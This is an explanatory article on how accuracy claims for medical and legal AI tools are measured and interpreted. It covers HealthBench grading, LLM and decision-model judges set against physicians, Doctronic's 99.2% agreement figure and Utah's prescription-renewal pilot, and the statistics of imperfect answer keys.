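OpenAI tested GPT-5 on HealthBench, its collection of physician-written rubrics, and published an overall score for the hardest conversations alongside error rates for three kinds of mistake. For one of these, inaccuracies, OpenAI used challenging conversations. Another is a failure to inform the user properly when a situation might be urgent. The third is a failure to allow for differences between countries in diseases, standard care or access to care. OpenAI's charts give these three rates for seven models, five of which appear here:

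| Model | Short of full marks, hardest conversations | Inaccuracies | Urgent situations | Global context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 53.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 59.7% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| gpt-5-main | 74.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| o3 | 68.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 13.7% |

The first column measures how far replies fall short of what physicians wanted, and the other three measure how often replies fail in a specific way. A reply that leaves out a useful question loses points in the first column without making any of the mistakes counted in the other three. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that gpt-5-thinking gets more than half of medicine wrong, or almost none of it.

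The size of the improvement between models varies just as much. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, the shortfall on the hardest conversations roughly halved, while errors in urgent situations fell by a factor of about 50. The ranking also changes, since the older o3 beats gpt-5-main on the overall score but has more than three times gpt-5-main's rate of inaccuracies.

The columns use different subsets of conversations as well as different criteria, so the grading rule alone doesn't explain the differences between them. At least two physicians validated each example behind the last three columns. A rate of 0.0% means the test found no failures, but failures may still occur in practice.

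### How automated graders work

Physicians can't mark every reply each time a developer tests a new model, so evaluators usually use a language model as the grader. The grader receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and outputs whether the reply meets that criterion, often with a short explanation. A program then adds up the points. Some evaluators send the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper.

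Evaluators check a HealthBench grader on cases that several physicians have marked. They compare the grader's verdicts with the physicians', and each physician's verdicts with those of colleagues who marked the same case. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the original grader.

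These results do not show that the graders are right more often than physicians. Suppose each physician marks 13% of criteria wrongly and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians would then agree on about 77% of criteria, which is close to the actual figure. If a grader also agrees with a physician on 77%, then by the formula for two-answer questions its error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, and would be 13% if its mistakes were independent of the physician's.

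A grader's mistakes can also distort the error rate more than a physician's, because strict and lenient physicians partly balance each other in a large panel, while a single grader marks every reply. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five graders on 6,853 items that physicians had marked. For the same replies, the physicians marked 23% of the criteria as unmet and GPT-5 marked about 42%, a difference of nearly 19 percentage points.

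A grader can also be too lenient and still have high overall agreement with physicians. One that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but find no mistakes. *MAM-AI* therefore reports agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met.

Graders seem to be too strict more often than too lenient. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, all nine graders scored replies below the physicians' adjudicated marks. But physicians are an imprecise standard too, because two physicians' scores for the same reply differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100 before adjudication. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a benchmark in which changing the grader moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 points. Scores from different graders shouldn't be ranked against each other, and *MeditronFO* compares models only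 under the same grader for this reason.

Graders do much better on clear-cut criteria. The grader in *APEX-Agents*, which marked tasks such as calculating a company's price-to-earnings ratio, matched the experts on 736 of 747 marks (98.5%). In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, although all the answers came from one model. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a test on 270 medical questions in which agreement with people ranged from 68% to 99%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of five AI judges in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends checking graders separately on each criterion. For example, a grader may be good at detecting whether a reply mentions a drug but poor at judging whether the treatment is appropriate.

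### Decision models and language models as judges

A different type of AI grader might be expected to make different mistakes. *Decision models* return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. In September and October 2026, the researchers behind *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. One of their nine tests used 406 combinations of a HealthBench reply and a criterion, drawn from 200 replies. The key was the physicians' majority verdict, and all five judges received the same criteria:

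| Judge | Verdicts that differed from the key | Criteria marked "not met" | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 22.9% | 40.1% | $0.01 |
| Decider | 24.6% | 35.0% | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.6% | 60.1% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.4% | 46.1% | $1.56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.6% | 47.8% | $0.43 |

According to the physicians, the replies failed 46.3% of the criteria. A fifth of Gemini's verdicts were wrong, but its total was almost exactly right because it wrongly accepted 42 criteria and wrongly rejected 41, so the errors nearly cancelled out. Luna wrongly rejected 88 and wrongly accepted 32, so it rated the replies considerably lower than the physicians did. A grader can therefore be accurate on average but unreliable on individual replies.

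Disagreement among physicians can't explain most of these mistakes. The researchers had removed ties, so in the 356 of 406 cases marked by two physicians, both gave the answer used in the key. Physicians could have disagreed only on the other 50 cases, which three or more had marked. Even if Gemini had been wrong on all 50, it would still have made 33 mistakes where the physicians were unanimous. On those 50 cases, physicians matched the majority of their colleagues 87% of the time, and no judge did significantly better or worse.

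The wording of the instructions also mattered. Adding a fixed definition of "met" as something present in the reply raised the share of wrong verdicts from about 20% to 28% for one version of the Decider. Jev's accuracy fell most on the criterion that a reply contain no harmful inaccuracies, which is met when something is absent. That criterion appeared in at most 13 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

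The two types of judge often made the same mistakes. The researchers compared 12 of Jev's most confident errors on HealthBench with the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of the 36 verdicts, 32 repeated Jev's error, compared with about 10 expected if the mistakes were independent. The overlap was smaller for the Decider, with 16 of 36 verdicts repeating its error, compared with about 9 expected. Combining the judges' verdicts did not significantly improve on the most accurate judge in any of the nine tests.

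The physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 items Jev got wrong. The models may share a weakness, or the physicians may have followed a convention that the criterion doesn't state. Rewriting the criterion would help only in the second case.

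## What accuracy claims for deployed tools rest on

A hospital or law firm choosing an AI tool often has little more than an advertised accuracy figure to go on. To interpret it, the buyer needs to know which answer key, grading rule and cases the vendor used. If the vendor compares the tool with people, the buyer also needs to know how the vendor scored them.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which are the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company, after an investigation found these figures "likely inaccurate".

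The word "severe" narrows what counts as an error. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", and someone must also judge a hallucination serious enough to count as severe. As with LexisNexis's promise about linked citations, a tool could meet the advertised standard and still make many other mistakes.

The rate also needs a unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, that would be about 54 severe errors. If the rate were per 100,000 statements and each summary had 20 statements, it would be about 1,080.

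A rate this low is very hard to verify. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours. An automated checker would be faster, but any errors it missed would make the measured rate lower than the true rate.

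Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate, and the settlement did not establish the true rate. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the settlement included no payment, but if Pieces advertises an accuracy metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result.

### Doctronic's 99.2%

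Doctronic makes an AI system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses and treatments. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let the system renew prescriptions, under a programme that temporarily relaxes laws for companies testing AI. At the time, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that the system's treatment plans matched physicians' 99.2% of the time.

The figure comes from a study by Doctronic's own researchers, all of whom own shares in the company. Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, examined 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits. The AI interviewed each patient and wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the same patient by video and wrote a second note. GPT-4 compared the two notes under several grading rules:

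| What counted as agreement | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Same leading diagnosis | 81.0% |
| At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched | 95.4% |
| Compatible treatment plans | 99.2% |

The rule for treatment plans was lenient. One patient had a sore throat, a headache and an upset stomach. The AI listed a viral infection as the most likely diagnosis and suggested a strep test, with antibiotics if it came back positive. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just had strep throat and decided to treat the patient for strep. GPT-4 counted the leading diagnoses as different but the plans as compatible. A plan that covers several possibilities has more chances to match the clinician's decision. GPT-4 also rated how similarly a clinician would interpret the two notes, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

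A bigger problem is that the clinicians received the AI's note before they saw the patient. In the sore-throat case, the clinician began the plan by noting that they had "reviewed plan of care from intake with patient". The intake appears to be the AI's note, so GPT-4 was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have influenced the clinicians and write that the findings "show agreement, not accuracy".

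The study also cites a test of a different system, made by K Health. The AI and the clinicians agreed in only 56.8% of 461 visits, but expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the clinicians' (77.1% against 67.1%). A system can therefore agree with clinicians much less often than Doctronic's does and still give good advice.

Doctronic described the study less carefully elsewhere. In its proposal to the state, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic says the study shows the "tremendous potential and accuracy" of the model. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) does explain that agreement is not correctness. But it also says the evaluators did not know who had written each note, whereas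 the study reports that hiding this from the physician reviewer was impractical.

The study's cases also differed from those in the programme. Most urgent-care patients have a new complaint, such as sinusitis or flu. The Utah programme covers renewals of 192 drugs, many of them for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, so the difficult part is noticing when a drug no longer suits a patient.

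### What Utah's programme has measured

Utah relied on physician review as well as the 99.2% figure. Under the agreement, a physician must review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review renewals after they go to the pharmacy, and later they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The main measure of accuracy is again agreement with physicians.

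Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Across both kinds of decision, the system and the first reviewer agreed on about 85% of requests.

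If the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of them considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it. Adding the second review can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved. The first physician approved 91% of the recommendations. If the second would also have approved 91% of all the recommendations, both would have approved 91 + 91 − 97 = 85%. The same recommendations could therefore have an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether renewal needs the approval of both physicians, the first one or either.

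The reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the AI and the reviewer may both approve a drug that is now dangerous, and the results will count this as agreement. Checking the patient's medical record could expose such mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered making access to those records a condition of the programme.

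Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked in April for the programme to be suspended. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the board's argument that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state replied that physicians were still checking every recommendation, and it called the system's caution "appropriate and welcome". The state has also begun an independent review. Meanwhile, the experiment has grown, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three other companies.

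### Five tools at one hospital

Buyers can test a tool themselves, but they need an answer key too. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months in 2019 following the radiology department of a large US hospital as it evaluated five AI tools. The managers, who were radiologists themselves, started with the tools' published scores. For most tools this was the AUC (the AUROC of the sepsis study), and for the brain-tumour tool it was a measure of how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts. The managers then ran each tool on the hospital's own cases and compared its output with an answer key made mostly by their own experts:

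| Tool | Published score | Key behind the published score | Key in the hospital's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, approved by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist |
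| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

None of the tools met expectations. The brain-tumour tool was clearly wrong when it marked part of a patient's scalp as tumour, but other results were harder to interpret. When the managers looked for explanations, they found that their experts used different methods to judge bone age and outline tumours. The managers also didn't know how often the experts agreed with each other or how consistent each expert was. One manager was unsure whether using the experts' opinions was a good way to test the machine.

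The published scores for the two breast tools relied on biopsies or follow-up, so uncertain expert labels do not explain everything. The hospital tested these tools against a weaker ground truth, and a drop in the score could have come from different patients, the radiologist's mistakes or both. The hospital's follow-up lasted only three months, and one manager objected that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong.

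The hospital took the tools for brain tumours, bone age and chest X-rays forward for further exploration and possible use. The future of the two breast tools was unclear. Accuracy did not determine these decisions. The managers considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm would do little harm. For the breast tools, the managers could not identify a benefit that would justify the extra errors or time.

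These are reasonable grounds for trying a tool, but the benefits were still only hoped for. The tests did not measure whether the brain-tumour and bone-age tools saved time. Lebovitz and colleagues do not give the tools' scores in the hospital's tests, so it is unclear how far performance fell. Tools from 2019 are also a poor guide to current ones.

### Claims to match or beat professionals

DoNotPay, a US company that sold subscriptions to an online legal service, advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in a September 2024 complaint that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's answers were as good as a human lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check them, which would mean the claim had no ground truth behind it.

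The FTC's order, finalised in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. It said the complaint concerned services it had long since discontinued and a few hundred customers.

To support a claim to match or beat professionals, the evaluator has to score the tool and the professionals on the same cases, against a key that neither has influenced. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. Their measured error rates depend on who wrote the key:

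| Key | Doctor's error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10% | 10% |
| The doctor's own answers | 0% | 18% |
| An independent expert who is wrong 10% of the time | 18% | 18% |
| The same expert, if the AI repeats half of the expert's mistakes | 18% | 10% |

The second row describes a study that scores an AI by its agreement with the treating doctor, so the AI can never score higher than the doctor, however good it is. The last row could describe an AI that learned from labels by the expert who also wrote the test, which makes the AI appear much better than an equally good doctor.

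Hayat and colleagues made a somewhat fairer comparison, in which a physician reviewed 97 visits where GPT-4 had classified the AI's and the clinician's leading diagnoses as different. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in 9, judged the diagnoses to be the same in 36, and could not choose in the other 17. This is stronger evidence for the AI than the 99.2% figure, because one person judged both notes. But the physician could tell which note was the AI's, and nobody reviewed the visits where the AI and the clinician had agreed and might both have been wrong.

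Even when an AI and physicians are graded against the same reference answers, the grading rule affects the size of the AI's advantage. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with Doctorina, an AI system unrelated to Doctronic, on 150 primary-care cases. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases and the physicians' in 57.0%, a gap of 25 percentage points. When the evaluators also accepted other plausible diagnoses listed in the reference, the scores rose to 97.3% and 85.0%, and the gap fell to 12.3 points. But relative to Doctorina's, the physicians' error rate rose, from about 2.4 times as high to about 5.6 times.

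Measured accuracy also depends on how much information is available. In *DoC* (2026), an AI system and an emergency medical technician tried to diagnose patients from 60 emergency conversations. With 30% of each conversation, the AI was right 70.0% of the time and the technician 61.7%. With the whole conversation, the AI was right 80.0% of the time and the technician 90.0%. All six of the technician's remaining mistakes may have been due to clinical details that nobody mentioned, in which case the correct answers in the key depended on information the technician could not have known.

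Comparisons between AI and people should also let the people work as they normally do. The managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' study found that the radiologists in the mammography tool's evaluation had not seen patients' earlier images. This gave them the same information as the AI, but a radiologist who ignored earlier images in practice would be committing malpractice. A comparison under those conditions can show whether the AI or the radiologist is better at reading a single image, but not which would make fewer mistakes in a clinic.

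Fair comparisons do not always favour AI. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), primary-care physicians and an AI system held telehealth consultations, and evaluators scored both with the same rubric. The physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses and the AI scored 73%. With only 30 consultations in each group, the confidence intervals overlap. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that recent AI models have matched or beaten clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but that these results do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

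### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA's rules on reference standards apply to AI that counts as a medical device. Its older guidance on diagnostic tests asks companies to use the word "agreement" when they compare a test with another fallible method, and that word fits Doctronic's 99.2%. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the standard, the manufacturer should also describe the instructions they followed, how much their answers varied and how the manufacturer resolved disagreements.

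These are recommendations, so a manufacturer may use another approach that it can justify to the FDA. They also matter only where the FDA chooses to act. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah's programme.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, those that help judges research and interpret the law, and many medical devices. A tool that helps a law firm with its research would not normally count as high-risk.

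A declared accuracy of 95% can still be hard to interpret, because the article does not prescribe a type of answer key or require the provider to state the key's error rate. The Act requires technical documentation on how the provider obtained and labelled its data, but this is for regulators, and a buyer may have to ask for it.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A buyer should therefore check which date applies to a product before expecting a declaration, and can require the same information in the contract in the meantime.

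### Matching the claim to the key

Each kind of answer key supports a different kind of claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The tool is on a par with these experts | Its agreement with them, and their agreement with each other |
| Its citations support its statements | A check of each statement against the cited source |
| It is more accurate than professionals | Scores for both on the same independent key |
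| It benefits patients or clients | Outcomes for comparable groups with and without the tool |

Better evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. At Penda Health, experts rated clinicians' decisions more highly when the clinicians used AI, but the randomised trial did not show that fewer treatments failed. About three months after Utah's programme launched, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were due in later phases.

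In the Utah results, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. This can be restated as a measured error rate of 9% when the ground truth for each recommendation is one Doctronic physician's opinion, based on the information the AI had gathered.

The second reviews give a rough idea of the key error rate. The second physician approved about two thirds of the recommendations that the first had questioned, or 6% of the total. If the two physicians were equally strict, the second would also have questioned about 6% that the first approved, so they would disagree on 12% of recommendations. For two physicians with the same error rate *r* and independent mistakes,

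2r(1 − r) = 0.12, so r ≈ 6.4%

The true error rate lies between the difference and the sum of the measured and key error rates, here 2.6% and 15.4%. A fuller version of the claim would read, "One of our physicians, looking at the same information as the AI, agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. Allowing for the physician's mistakes, we estimate between 3% and 15% of the recommendations were wrong."

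Even this range is too narrow. If the 91% came from about 180 recommendations (72% of 250 requests), chance alone could put the measured error rate between about 5% and 14%. The true rate could then be between 0% and 20%. The estimate of *r* also leaves out mistakes that both physicians would make, such as approving a drug because the patient had not mentioned an illness.

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would need to address each of these gaps. Agreement with outside physicians could show that the system applies renewal rules as a physician would, and medical records could show how often it misses an important illness, but neither would show how often patients come to harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. Because a physician would have authorised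 every one of those renewals, the result would also be little evidence of how safe the system is once it works alone.

### When an imperfect key is enough

Many organisations can't wait for perfect ground truth, and some argue that they don't need it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that the truth may be unknowable, slow to emerge, expensive to establish or withheld by people who could provide it. They propose measuring only the difference in risk between a new system and the one it would replace. In their example, two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores are far apart. An organisation that already accepts the risks of this process can ask whether replacing one of the two people with AI would increase them.

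There is a good mathematical reason for comparing systems this way. For yes-or-no questions, the difference between the measured error rates of systems A and B is

m_A − m_B = (e_A − e_B) − 2(c_A − c_B)

The key error rate cancels out, so a flawed key can still allow a fair comparison of two tools if both repeat its mistakes equally often. But a buyer is unlikely to know the last term, the difference in how often the tools repeat the key's mistakes, which can be large enough to reverse their ranking. Chen and colleagues warn that agreement may be misleading when one system has learned from another's data.

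Some of their proposed measures don't need an answer key. One is consistency, meaning whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rephrases the question. Consistency is worth measuring, but a system that renewed every prescription in Utah would be perfectly consistent. It would also have agreed with the first reviewer on about 74% of requests, assuming that the reviewer would have renewed the prescriptions in the "overly cautious" referrals. Doctronic's system agreed on 85%. An evaluator who looked only at consistency could therefore prefer the system that renews everything, even though it is dangerous, and might not think it much worse than Doctronic's after looking only at agreement.

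The other argument is that a tool's error rate matters less if a professional checks its work. This seems right for the chest X-ray tool, because a radiologist would read every image anyway. The main risk is that the tool might send an urgent case to the back of the queue, and the hospital could measure that directly.

Supervision is less reassuring when the professional starts from the AI's answer, because a reviewer who misses more mistakes agrees with the AI more often, which makes it look more accurate. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer never overrules a correct answer. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes will overrule the AI in 4% of cases and miss a mistake in 1%, giving an agreement rate of 96%. A hurried reviewer who catches 30% will overrule it in 1.5% of cases and miss a mistake in 3.5%, giving an agreement rate of 98.5%.

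An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch an AI tool's mistakes has to measure how well they do it. It could add cases with known errors to their normal work, or have them decide some cases before they see the AI's answer. The answer key for these cases has to be reliable, but a few hundred cases may be enough, so it is practical to check each one against records or ask several independent experts.
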